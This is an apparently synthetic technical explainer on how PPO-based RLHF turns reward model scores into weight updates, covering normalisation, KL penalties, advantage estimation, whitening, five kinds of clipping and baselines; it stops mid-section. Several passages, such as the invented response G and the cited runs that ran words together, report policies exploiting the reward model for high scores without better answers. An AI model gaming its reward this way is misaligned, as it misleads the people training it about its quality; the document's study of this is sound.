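# Reward scaling, baselines, gradient clipping and reward sanitising in PPO-based RLHF

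## How a reward model's score becomes a weight update in PPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, in three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pre-trained model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning). They then show people pairs of responses, ask which is better, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict the choice. Finally, the language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The classic algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

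Roughly ten operations lie between the reward model's output and a change in the language model's weights. Most take only a line or two of code, but they matter more than that suggests. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) rebuilt OpenAI's experiments on summarising Reddit posts and listed over twenty details of this kind in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. They think such details partly explain why outsiders have had trouble reproducing OpenAI's results.

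### Sampling and scoring

Each round of training starts with a batch of prompts (512 in Huang and colleagues' runs). For each prompt $x$, the policy $\pi_\theta$ (the language model being trained, with weights $\theta$) samples a response $y$ one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The program stores the log-probability of each sampled token for comparison in later steps.

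The reward model takes in the prompt and response together and outputs one number, the raw score $r(x,y)$, which Huang and colleagues read at the end-of-sequence (EOS) token. This number has no natural zero. The reward model's training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $y_c$ is the response that people chose, $y_r$ the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged. The zero does wander in practice. Huang and colleagues trained the same 2.8-billion-parameter reward model from four random seeds; its mean score on validation data averaged 0.9, with a standard deviation of 2.4 between seeds.

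Score normalisation deals with this before PPO begins. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reconstruction of OpenAI's 2019 RLHF code, gives the recipe. Score a sample of responses, take the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma_D$ of the scores, and from then on use

$$\tilde r = g\,r + b, \qquad g = \frac{1}{\sigma_D}, \qquad b = -g\mu,$$

so that the sample has mean 0 and variance 1. OpenAI's code took the sample from the pre-trained model. Huang and colleagues only shifted the scores, without scaling them, so that the reference summaries in their dataset averaged zero.

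At the same point, the code may also clip the score to a fixed range, substitute a constant if the response never finished, or repair a missing or infinite value (reward sanitising). The result is the transformed score, $\tilde r(x,y)$.

### From one score to a reward at every token

PPO does not maximise the transformed score alone. The objective in RLHF is

$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\tilde r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

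The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of a model, usually the supervised fine-tuned one. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's distribution over responses has moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

The code spreads that price over the tokens. Write $s_t$ for the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$, and $a_t$ for the token sampled there. The per-token reward is

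$$r_t = -\beta \,\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where the logarithm of the ratio is simply the difference between the token's two log-probabilities. The last token, at position $T$, also receives $\tilde r(x,y)$. Added up over a response, these rewards give a one-sample estimate of the objective above.

In a three-token example from a Hugging Face post, the reference policy gives the tokens log-probabilities of −3.3213, −4.9980 and −3.8690, and the trained policy gives them −3.6528, −5.0406 and −3.2339. Subtracting the first set from the second gives −0.3315, −0.0426 and 0.6351. With a score of 0.4 added at the last token and $\beta = 0.15$ (the starting value in OpenAI's code for two stylistic tasks), the three rewards are 0.050, 0.006 and 0.305. The post omits the penalty's minus sign, but the rewards here include it. The first two tokens receive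 small bonuses because the trained policy gives them lower probabilities than the reference policy does, which makes their terms in the KL estimate negative even though the KL divergence itself never is.

The penalty coefficient $\beta$ can change during training. OpenAI's 2019 code raised $\beta$ when the measured divergence exceeded a target of 6 and lowered it when the divergence fell below that target, whereas Huang and colleagues list a single value of 0.05.

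### Estimating advantages

Policy gradient methods, the family to which PPO belongs, change the weights in the direction

$$\sum_t w_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The gradient term is the direction that makes token $a_t$ more probable, and $w_t$ sets the size and sign of the step. The simplest choice for $w_t$ is the return, the sum of rewards from token $t$ onwards. Returns are noisy, so practitioners subtract a baseline, which can be a constant, the batch mean, or a prediction of the return.

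PPO uses a prediction. A value function $V(s_t)$, in RLHF typically a second network the size of a language model, learns to estimate the return still to come. Huang and colleagues start it from the reward model's weights. The advantage of a token is then how much better things went than $V$ predicted, and PPO computes it by generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

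Each $\delta_t$ is a one-step prediction error: the reward just received, plus the new value prediction, minus the old one. The prediction after the last token is set to zero. A discount $\gamma$ below 1 makes later rewards count for less, but RLHF code commonly sets it to 1, which removes the discounting. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how far each error spreads back to earlier tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives 0.95 as a common default. At $\lambda = 0$, each token's advantage is just its own $\delta_t$, which has little noise but is biased if $V$ is wrong. At $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the full return minus $V(s_t)$, which has less bias but more noise.

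Suppose $V$ predicted 0.20, 0.25 and 0.30 at the three tokens above. The surprises are then 0.100, 0.056 and 0.005. We compute the advantages backwards from the last token. The third is 0.005, the second is 0.056 + 0.95 × 0.005 = 0.061, and the first is 0.100 + 0.95 × 0.061 = 0.158.

The factor of 0.95 compounds with each token, so in a 53-token response, the length that Huang and colleagues sampled, the final score directly enters the first token's advantage with a weight of $0.95^{52}$, or about 0.07. An early token's advantage therefore depends mostly on the value function, and increases when the function's prediction rises over the next few tokens.

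### Whitening

Before computing the loss, the code usually whitens the advantages by subtracting the batch's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Lambert explains in *Lecture 4* of the course that goes with his book that without this step, a batch with uniformly high or low rewards can produce an outsized gradient.

OpenAI's 2019 code also whitened the per-token rewards before computing advantages. It subtracted the mean, divided by the standard deviation, then added the mean back. In Hugging Face's example of nine rewards between 1.2 and 2.0, the mean stays at 1.6 while the rewards spread out to between 0.05 and 3.15. Huang and colleagues treat this step as optional.

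Whitening resembles score normalisation, and people call both "normalisation". Score normalisation uses a mean and standard deviation fixed before PPO starts, so a given response to a given prompt keeps the same transformed score throughout training. Whitening computes these statistics from the current batch, so the same response can get a different value depending on the other responses in the batch. Score normalisation also changes only the score, whereas reward whitening rescales the score and the KL penalty together.

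### The loss and the step

Sampling responses from a large model is expensive, so PPO may take several gradient steps on one batch. After the first step the weights differ from those that produced the responses, and PPO tracks the difference through a probability ratio:

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy as it was when it sampled the batch. It is a different model from the reference policy, which stays frozen for the whole run. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

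$$L^{\text{CLIP}}_t = \min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),$$

with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still states PPO's objective in this form. The formula goes flat in two cases. If a token has a positive advantage and is already more than 20% likelier than at sampling time, its gradient is zero. The same holds for a token with a negative advantage whose probability has already fallen by more than 20%. Everywhere else the token receives an ordinary policy gradient update, including when its probability has drifted far in the wrong direction.

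Schulman and colleagues tested PPO with and without the limit on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. The second average is negative because of a very bad result on one task. The tests also used small networks learning to walk from scratch, so the results may not carry over to fine-tuning a language model. In RLHF the limit may never take effect, because every ratio equals 1 when there is only one gradient step per batch. Lambert reports that language model developers often train this way, but the Tülu 3 project made four passes per batch for its models of 8 and 70 billion parameters and one pass at 405 billion.

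The value function trains alongside the policy. Its target is $\hat G_t = \hat A_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, with the advantage as it stood before whitening, and its loss is the squared error. Many implementations add a limit of their own:

$$L^{V}_t = \tfrac12\max\Big[(V - \hat G_t)^2,\; \big(\mathrm{clip}(V, V_{\text{old}}-\epsilon_v, V_{\text{old}}+\epsilon_v) - \hat G_t\big)^2\Big].$$

The total loss is $-L^{\text{CLIP}} + c_1 L^{V}$, averaged over tokens. Huang and colleagues set $c_1$ to 0.1, while the typical range in Lambert's lecture is 0.5 to 1.0.

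When averaging, if the code divides each response's loss by its length, a token in a five-token response carries twice the weight of a token in a ten-token one.

The program then computes the gradient $G$ of this loss. If the codebase clips gradients, it next replaces $G$ with $G \cdot \min(1, c/\lVert G\rVert)$, where $c$ is a chosen threshold. The optimiser, usually Adam or its variant AdamW, then moves each weight by the learning rate times a running average of its gradient, divided by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. This division cancels much of the gradient's overall scale. After the planned number of passes, the updated policy becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and samples the next batch.

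By the end, the raw score has become a weight on each sampled token. On the first gradient step, that weight is the whitened advantage divided by the denominator used to average the loss. On later steps, the ratio $\rho_t$ multiplies the weight, unless the token falls in the flat part of the objective, where the weight is zero. Gradient clipping may then scale all the weights down by the same factor. The resulting weights are the effective training signal, and they can look quite different from the reward model's scores.

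### Five operations called "clipping"

The word "clipping" attaches to five separate operations along this route, and a setting labelled simply "clip" could be any of them.

- Score clipping limits the reward model's score for a whole response to a fixed range, before the KL penalty joins it.
- Advantage clipping limits the estimated advantage of a token, so that no single token can dominate the update.
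- Ratio clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability further than $\epsilon$ from where it stood at sampling time.
- Value clipping limits how far the value function's prediction can usefully move from the one it made at sampling time.
- Gradient clipping shrinks the whole gradient, across all tokens and weights at once, when its length exceeds a threshold.

### Eight responses

An invented batch makes these operations easier to compare. It holds eight responses to one prompt, with these raw scores:

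| Response | Raw score | Note |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | |
| B | 1.9 | |
| C | 1.6 | |
| D | 1.2 | |
| E | 0.8 | |
| F | −0.5 | |
| G | 9.0 | exploits the reward model |
| H | NaN | no usable score |

Responses A to F are ordinary and range from good to poor. G is bad text that the reward model rates highly. Huang and colleagues saw this happen in two of their runs with one-billion-parameter models, where the policy learned to run words together without spaces. Those runs reached a higher value of the RLHF objective than the others, yet GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred their summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. G's score of 9.0 is realistic, since the highest validation scores from their largest reward models averaged 11.75. H's score is NaN ("not a number"), which computers return for undefined results such as zero divided by zero.

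Every operation described above changes these eight numbers or the token weights computed from them. People disagree about which operations change what the model learns to do and which only change how smoothly it trains. Those who regard the steps as absorbable point out that the value function, $\beta$ or the learning rate can undo a constant shift or a constant factor. Others call the steps necessary because, in their experience, PPO on unnormalised, unlimited rewards trains badly or not at all. Those who call the steps distorting mainly object to whitening and similar operations, which make a response's weight depend on the other responses in its batch or group and so replace the stated objective with a different one. Some researchers think it is useful to change the objective deliberately, since a raw score that puts G far above A is a poor thing to maximise.

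## The view that other settings can absorb baselines and constant scaling

People who hold the absorption view think that subtracting 5 from every score, or halving every score, makes little real difference to PPO, because a different value function, β or learning rate would cancel the change. The mathematics behind this view is short and largely sound, but it relies on assumptions that real training code only sometimes meets.

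### The arbitrary zero

The reward model's loss fixes only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so the zero is arbitrary and could even differ from one prompt to the next. Huang and colleagues trained four seeds at each of three model sizes and scored the same validation data with all of them. The ± figures give the standard deviation between seeds:

| Reward model | Mean score | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Validation accuracy |
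|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2.11 ± 0.94 | 1.66 ± 0.09 | 62.8% ± 0.2 |
| 2.8B | 0.93 ± 2.39 | 1.36 ± 0.21 | 66.9% ± 0.3 |
| 6.9B | 4.78 ± 1.55 | 1.91 ± 0.08 | 68.9% ± 0.4 |

At 2.8B, the reward models trained from four different seeds predict people's choices almost equally well, but their mean scores differ by more than the scores one model gives to a typical pair of summaries. A score of 3 could be excellent from one model and mediocre from another. Huang and colleagues store their correction for this offset as a bias in the reward model's output layer.

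The spread is much steadier between seeds because the logistic loss depends on the size of the differences between scores. Under this loss, a difference of 1 means a predicted 73% chance that people will prefer the higher-scoring response, and a difference of 2 means an 88% chance. Doubling all the scores would change these predictions and the loss. The scale of the scores is therefore meaningful, at least if the reward model is well calibrated. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the score difference, as it should, but that the predicted probabilities fitted the observed rates poorly. An argument for ignoring the scale has to be based on how PPO uses the scores.

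### Why a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged

Write $R$ for a response's transformed score minus its whole KL penalty. The policy gradient weights each response's $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ by $R$. Subtracting a baseline $b$ from $R$ changes the average gradient by $-b$ times the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, and that average is zero:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)} = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

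Probabilities sum to 1, so a baseline that is the same for every response to a prompt adds zero to the expected gradient. The same proof works token by token, with $a_t$ in place of $y$ and $s_t$ in place of $x$. The baseline can depend on the prompt and all earlier tokens, so a value function qualifies. It cannot depend on the token whose gradient it multiplies, because then $b$ could not come outside the sum.

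The result is much older than RLHF. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved it for a class of algorithms he named REINFORCE, provided the baseline is independent of the network's output given the network's weights and input. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, treated the baseline as a control variate, a quantity with a known average that one subtracts from a noisy estimate to reduce its variance. Since the baseline's contribution averages to zero whatever its value, they concluded that one can choose it purely to reduce variance.

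The KL penalty makes the reward depend on the weights, because $R$ contains $-\beta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. A full derivative therefore has an extra term, $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)]$, but by the same identity this term is zero. RLHF code can thus compute the penalty as a plain number and add it to the score without tracking its gradient, as Hugging Face's *RLOO Trainer* documentation describes.

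The saving in variance can be large. Suppose scores have the mean and spread of the 6.9B reward model, 4.78 and 1.91. With no baseline, the average squared weight on a response is 4.78² + 1.91², or about 26.5. With the mean subtracted it is 1.91², or about 3.7. If the length of the gradient is unrelated to the score, the second estimator needs roughly a seventh as many samples for the same precision. When they are related, the mean is no longer quite the best choice. The variance is lowest at

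$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[R\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\rVert^2\big]},$$

an average of the rewards that counts responses with long gradients more heavily. Greensmith and colleagues showed that the popular average-reward baseline can fall short of the optimum, and that even the true value function can.

### Constant, leave-one-out and group-mean baselines

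The simplest baseline is a constant that someone sets by hand, or a running average of past rewards. Neither can follow the difference between an easy prompt and a hard one, or the prompt-specific offset that the reward model's loss leaves free. If the program samples $K$ responses to each prompt, the responses can serve as baselines for one another. The leave-one-out baseline for response $i$ is the mean reward of the others:

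$$b_i = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} R_j.$$

The proof applies exactly because $b_i$ is computed without $R_i$ and the program samples the responses independently. Lambert makes the same point, and the survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes the resulting estimator, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), as unbiased.

The mean $\bar R$ of the whole group includes $R_i$, so it breaks the condition. The damage is easy to compute. Since $\bar R = \frac{1}{K}\big(R_i + (K-1)\,b_i\big)$,

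$$R_i - \bar R = \Big(1 - \frac1K\Big)(R_i - b_i).$$

Subtracting the mean of the whole group, instead of the mean of the other responses, shrinks every advantage by the same factor, which is 0.5 for two responses and 0.75 for four. The expected gradient keeps its direction, and a larger learning rate restores its length. *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents* (2025) writes the leave-one-out objective with $1/(n-1)$ in front of the sum over $n$ responses, where one would expect $1/n$. This exactly corrects the shrinkage if the advantages are distances from the group mean. The factor is constant only if every prompt has the same number of responses. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that replaces PPO's value function with the group's mean, also divides by the group's standard deviation in its original form, which a constant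 cannot absorb.

In the batch of eight responses from the previous section, seven have a usable score. Ignoring the KL penalty, their advantages are:

| Response | Raw score | Constant baseline of 1.2 | Leave-one-out | Group mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.4 | 1.20 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| B | 1.9 | 0.70 | −0.52 | −0.44 |
| C | 1.6 | 0.40 | −0.87 | −0.74 |
| D | 1.2 | 0.00 | −1.33 | −1.14 |
| E | 0.8 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −1.54 |
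| F | −0.5 | −1.70 | −3.32 | −2.84 |
| G | 9.0 | 7.80 | 7.77 | 6.66 |

The last two columns differ by a factor of 6/7 in every row. The constant baseline makes B and C more probable, while the other two make them less probable, because G's score of 9.0 has raised the average they are compared with. Without G in the group, B's leave-one-out advantage would be +0.80. "Unbiased" describes the average over many such batches, and any one batch can make a decent response less probable.

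How much the choice matters in practice is partly visible in the experiments of Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*. They trained models of about 7 billion parameters on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues, and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries or answers in the datasets. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Baseline | Summaries | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
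|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | Running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Vanilla policy gradient | Learned value function, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses | Leave-one-out | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses | Leave-one-out | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| PPO | Learned value function | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

A single running average did as well as a learned network that predicts the return at every token, which is good evidence for the absorption view that one valid baseline can replace another. RLOO, which uses a leave-one-out baseline, did clearly better than either, although it has the same expected gradient as the running average. Part of the gain probably comes from lower variance, but RLOO also sampled two or four responses per prompt, so the comparison does not isolate the baseline. PPO's poor results are weaker evidence than they seem, because its Llama model wrote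 dialogue answers averaging only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses.

### Multiplying the score is dividing β

For scaling, the argument starts from the policy that would maximise the RLHF objective if training could reach it. Fix a prompt and define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\tilde r(y)/\beta}.$$

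Solving the definition for $\tilde r$ and substituting it into the objective gives

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[\tilde r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big] = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the reference policy reweighted by the exponential of the score divided by $\beta$.

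Adding a constant $b$ to every score multiplies each term by the same factor $e^{b/\beta}$, which cancels when we divide by $Z$. The factor still cancels if the constant differs between prompts. Multiplying every score by $c$ changes the exponent to $c\,\tilde r/\beta$, which is the same as keeping the original scores and using a coefficient of $\beta/c$.

If a developer divides scores by a spread of 1.9 and leaves β at 0.05, the optimum becomes the one that the undivided scores would have at β = 0.095. Suppose response A scores half a point higher than response B before the division, and the reference policy finds them equally likely. The optimal policy prefers A by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1, before the division and by about 190 to 1 afterwards. To keep the original optimum, the developer would also have to lower β to about 0.026.

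Real runs stop well short of an optimum as extreme as these, but the equivalence does not depend on reaching it. At every step,

$$\nabla_\theta\big[c\,\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big] = c\,\nabla_\theta\Big[\mathbb{E}[\tilde r] - \frac{\beta}{c}\,\mathrm{KL}\Big].$$

The remaining factor $c$ scales the whole gradient, and a change of learning rate can cancel it. Advantage whitening removes it anyway, and Adam is nearly insensitive to it. If the code adjusts β during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, as OpenAI's 2019 code did, β compensates for the scale after some delay.

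A fixed β has to be matched to the reward scale by hand. Huang and colleagues shifted their scores without rescaling them and used β = 0.05 at every model size. Relative to the spread of each reward model's scores, this β is 0.030 at 1B, 0.037 at 2.8B and 0.026 at 6.9B. Whether these differences are an inconsistency depends on how the scores are calibrated. If a one-point difference means the same thing in all three models, a shared β is consistent, and dividing the scores by their spread would introduce a discrepancy.

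Scaling the score and the KL penalty together multiplies the whole objective by a constant, so the optimum does not change and β needs no adjustment. Reward whitening rescales both in this way, whereas score normalisation changes only the score and so shifts the effective β.

In *Don't throw away your value model!*, Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) wanted to reuse PPO's value function after training to guide a search over possible continuations. The search adds raw per-token rewards to the value function's predictions. After a run with reward whitening, the two were in different units, because the value function had learned to predict whitened returns and so had absorbed a scaling factor that nobody had recorded. Its predictions therefore fitted only the rewards of its own training run.

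### The redundancy argument for normalising and whitening

Together, these points amount to the stronger claim that PPO needs neither score normalisation nor reward whitening, because other free parameters can reproduce the effect of each.

Take whitening first. Within one batch it replaces each per-token reward $r_t$ by $g\,r_t + h$, where $g$ is one over the batch's standard deviation and $h$ restores the mean. With no discounting, the return from token $t$ onwards becomes

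$$G'_t = g\,G_t + h\,(T - t + 1),$$

because $h$ arrives once for every remaining token. Suppose the value function goes through the same transformation, so that $V'(s_t) = g\,V(s_t) + h\,(T-t+1)$. The offsets cancel in the subtraction, leaving $A'_t = G'_t - V'(s_t) = g\,A_t$. Advantage whitening then divides out $g$, and the policy receives exactly the update it would have received without reward whitening. The value function's squared error grows by $g^2$, which a smaller coefficient $c_1$ offsets.

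Score normalisation reduces to the same case. It replaces the score $r$ with $g\,r + b$ and leaves the KL penalty unchanged. Apart from the constant $b$ on the last token, the per-token rewards are exactly $g$ times those of a run on raw scores with KL coefficient $\beta/g$. If the raw-score run has return $G_t$, the normalised run has return $g\,G_t + b$. The value function learns the same scaling and shift, so $b$ cancels in the advantage, and advantage whitening again removes the factor $g$.

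The derivation computes the advantage as return minus prediction, which corresponds to λ = 1, whereas most code uses about 0.95. This difference matters little because GAE is linear in rewards and predictions, so a matching change in both still scales every advantage by $g$. The derivation also treats $g$ and $h$ as constants, although whitening recomputes them for each batch. With large batches they change little from one batch to the next, but they can still drift over a run. When PPO takes several gradient steps on one batch, the value function changes between steps, so the $V$ in its own loss is no longer the one used to compute the advantages. The term $h\,(T-t+1)$ is a more serious problem because the value function must predict how many tokens are still to come, and the argument for whitening fails when response lengths vary.

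The value clipping limit also needs to scale with the reward, because it is in the same units. Huang and colleagues set it to 0.2. If the rewards grow tenfold and the limit does not, the value function takes ten times as many batches to cover the same relative distance.

For score normalisation the argument is sound, provided someone retunes β and the value settings and the value function has had time to adapt.

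### Before the value function adapts

Suppose the code subtracts $b$ from every final score and the value function has not yet learned about it. Only the last prediction error $\delta_T$ changes, by $-b$. GAE passes this error backwards, shrinking it by λ at each step, so with γ = 1 the advantage at token $t$ changes by

$$-b\,\lambda^{T-t}.$$

At λ = 1, the advantage changes by the same amount at every token, so the mean removal in advantage whitening cancels the change exactly. At λ = 0.95, the change is larger at later tokens. In a 53-token response, the last token's advantage drops by $b$ and the first token's by $0.07b$, and the average drop is $0.35b$. If all responses have this length, removing the mean leaves the last token's advantage $0.65b$ too low and the first token's $0.28b$ too high.

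With a fixed response length, this shift still only adds noise. It is the same whichever token the model samples at a given position, so the proof above applies. But responses usually end when the model produces an EOS token, and then the shift depends on which token it samples. The shift is $-b$ for an EOS token but only about $-0.36b$ for a token that leads to 20 more, since $0.95^{20}$ is about 0.36. So subtracting an arbitrary constant from the reward temporarily discourages the model from ending its response, and adding one encourages it.

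PPO's very short answers in Ahmadian and colleagues' dialogue experiment are consistent with an incentive of this kind. PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, while those from vanilla policy gradient, with λ = 1, averaged 39.1. However, Ahmadian and colleagues did not look for the cause, and the two methods also differ in ratio clipping.

The incentive lasts only as long as the value function is wrong. With value clipping at 0.2 per batch, the value function needs at least about 24 batches to learn an offset of 4.78, out of the roughly 1,950 in one of Huang and colleagues' runs. In their set-up, the value function starts as a copy of the reward model, so it inherits the bias that centres the scores. But the reward model's outputs are meaningful only at the EOS token, and at other tokens they are almost always negative. In one of their examples, the output is −4.87 at the first token and 0.65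 at the last. A value function that starts with these outputs underestimates the return of the early tokens by several points, regardless of the constant subtracted from the score.

### Baselines and the path of a single run

The unbiasedness proof concerns the average over all the samples the policy could have produced, but a run follows one sequence of samples, and each update changes what the policy samples next. Williams wrote alongside his theorem that it gives no basis for choosing between baselines, and that in experiments the choice could make "a big difference in qualitative behavior". In one of his examples, a unit draws a number from a normal distribution and learns the distribution's mean and spread. If rewards were never negative and there was no baseline, the spread could shrink to zero before the mean had reached any peak of the reward.

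*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) separated this effect from variance using a bandit, a problem with a single decision among a few actions. The actions had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the policy started with a probability of only 0.6% on the best one. Because variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, baselines half a point above and half a point below $b^*$ give equally noisy gradients. Over fifteen runs each, the higher baseline led to the best action every time. With the lower one, the policy quickly settled on a single action, which in some runs was the second-best.

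A low baseline gives nearly every sampled action a positive advantage, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, which Chung and colleagues call committal behaviour. A high baseline makes most sampled actions less probable, so the policy keeps trying others. They also proved that in one three-action bandit, the minimum-variance baseline can trap the policy on a worse action, while with a noisier baseline the policy reaches the best action with certainty. Similarly, *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) concludes that the main benefit of using the value function as a baseline is to make updates less aggressive, and that the variance is unbounded with or without it.

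With an uncentred reward model, PPO would start out committal. If scores were roughly normal with a mean of 4.78 and a standard deviation of 1.91, and there were no baseline, more than 99% of sampled responses would have a positive weight. It is uncertain how far the bandit results carry over to PPO. The proofs concern natural policy gradient, a variant that in these bandits divides each update by the action's probability and so takes very large steps on rare actions. Chung and colleagues proved a favourable convergence result for the ordinary policy gradient in a two-action bandit. None of these experiments had a KL penalty, which pulls a collapsing policy back towards the reference. In RLHF the value function and advantage whitening also centre the weights, so the committal phase should be short. Still, the absorption view needs more than the unbiasedness theorem to show that two baselines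 train the same model.

### Ratio clipping and fixed scores

Ratio clipping also depends on where zero lies, because the advantage's sign determines whether the upper or lower limit applies to a token. Response B has an advantage of +0.70 with the constant baseline in the table above and −0.52 with the leave-one-out baseline, so changing the baseline changes which limit applies to its tokens. The unbiasedness proof holds over repeated gradient steps as long as the probability ratio multiplies every term, because the ratio corrects for sampling from the older policy. The proof fails once clipping sets some terms to zero, because which terms are zeroed depends on the sampled token and the sign of its advantage. The effect is probably small in RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues found that clipping was active less than 5% of the time on average, and that turning it off slightly improved the reward.

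The offset matters more when some responses bypass the reward model and receive a fixed score, such as the −1 that Huang and colleagues give to a response with no EOS token. If a reward model's ordinary scores average 4.78, a score of −1 is a penalty of three standard deviations. But a 2.8B reward model whose mean score is one standard deviation below the average across seeds for that size has a mean of about −1.5. Without centring, a fixed score of −1 would then place an unfinished response above a typical finished one.

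## The view that PPO needs normalising and clipping to work

Many people who have trained models with PPO report that it often fails on plain rewards, and that adding a few lines of code for normalising and clipping fixes the problem. They are therefore not persuaded by the argument that other settings can absorb a shift or a scale. Their view rests more on experiments than on derivations, and the experiments began well before anyone applied PPO to language models.

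### Game scores and simulated robots

Reward clipping comes from game-playing agents. In *Human-Level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) trained the same algorithm on dozens of Atari games, some of which award one point at a time and others hundreds. They clipped every reward to between −1 and 1 so that they could use one learning rate for all the games, but this meant the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one. The original reason for clipping is weak in RLHF, where a run usually has one reward model and the developer can choose a learning rate to suit its scale.

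Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) made a much broader claim in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, which compared PPO with its predecessor, trust region policy optimization (TRPO). TRPO puts a hard limit on the KL divergence between successive policies, while PPO uses ratio clipping. Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) summarise the result in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, saying that much of PPO's improvement in reward may come from small code changes rather than the algorithm itself. Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation was one of the changes that helped.

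*What Matters for On-Policy Deep Actor-Critic Methods?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) then compared many such choices within one codebase. According to Zheng and colleagues, policy initialisation had a significant influence, while normalising the advantages brought no significant improvement. They also cite Engstrom and colleagues for the belief that reward clipping can be useless or even harmful in traditional reinforcement learning. So this older work is good evidence that implementation details matter, but weaker evidence that normalising and clipping matter most.

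### Three treatments of the score in a 7B model

Zheng and colleagues tested these steps on language models, starting from a Chinese version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on a million examples of instructions and dialogues. They then trained it with PPO on prompts from a set of 20,000 that called for helpfulness and 8,000 that tested harmlessness. They sampled 128 responses per round and initialised the value function with the reward model's weights. For most comparisons, they used a random subset of the Chinese data and stopped each run once they had seen enough to compare the methods.

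Zheng and colleagues found that plain PPO led to what they call pattern collapse. The policy settled into fixed habits that earned unusually high scores from the reward model, but people and GPT-4 saw no matching improvement in the answers. The training loss looked healthy throughout. They then tried three ways of controlling the numbers used to compute the update.

To scale the reward, they divided each score by the standard deviation of a rolling discounted sum of past rewards, without subtracting a mean or clipping. The training curves followed the same course with and without scaling, contrary to what Engstrom and colleagues had found.

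The absorption view predicts this null result, because the runs in this comparison seem to have had no KL penalty, and so no effective β for the division to change. Zheng and colleagues introduced the KL penalty separately, as a constraint on the policy.

**Normalising and clipping the reward.** Here they subtracted the mean, divided by the standard deviation and cut off the result at a limit δ:

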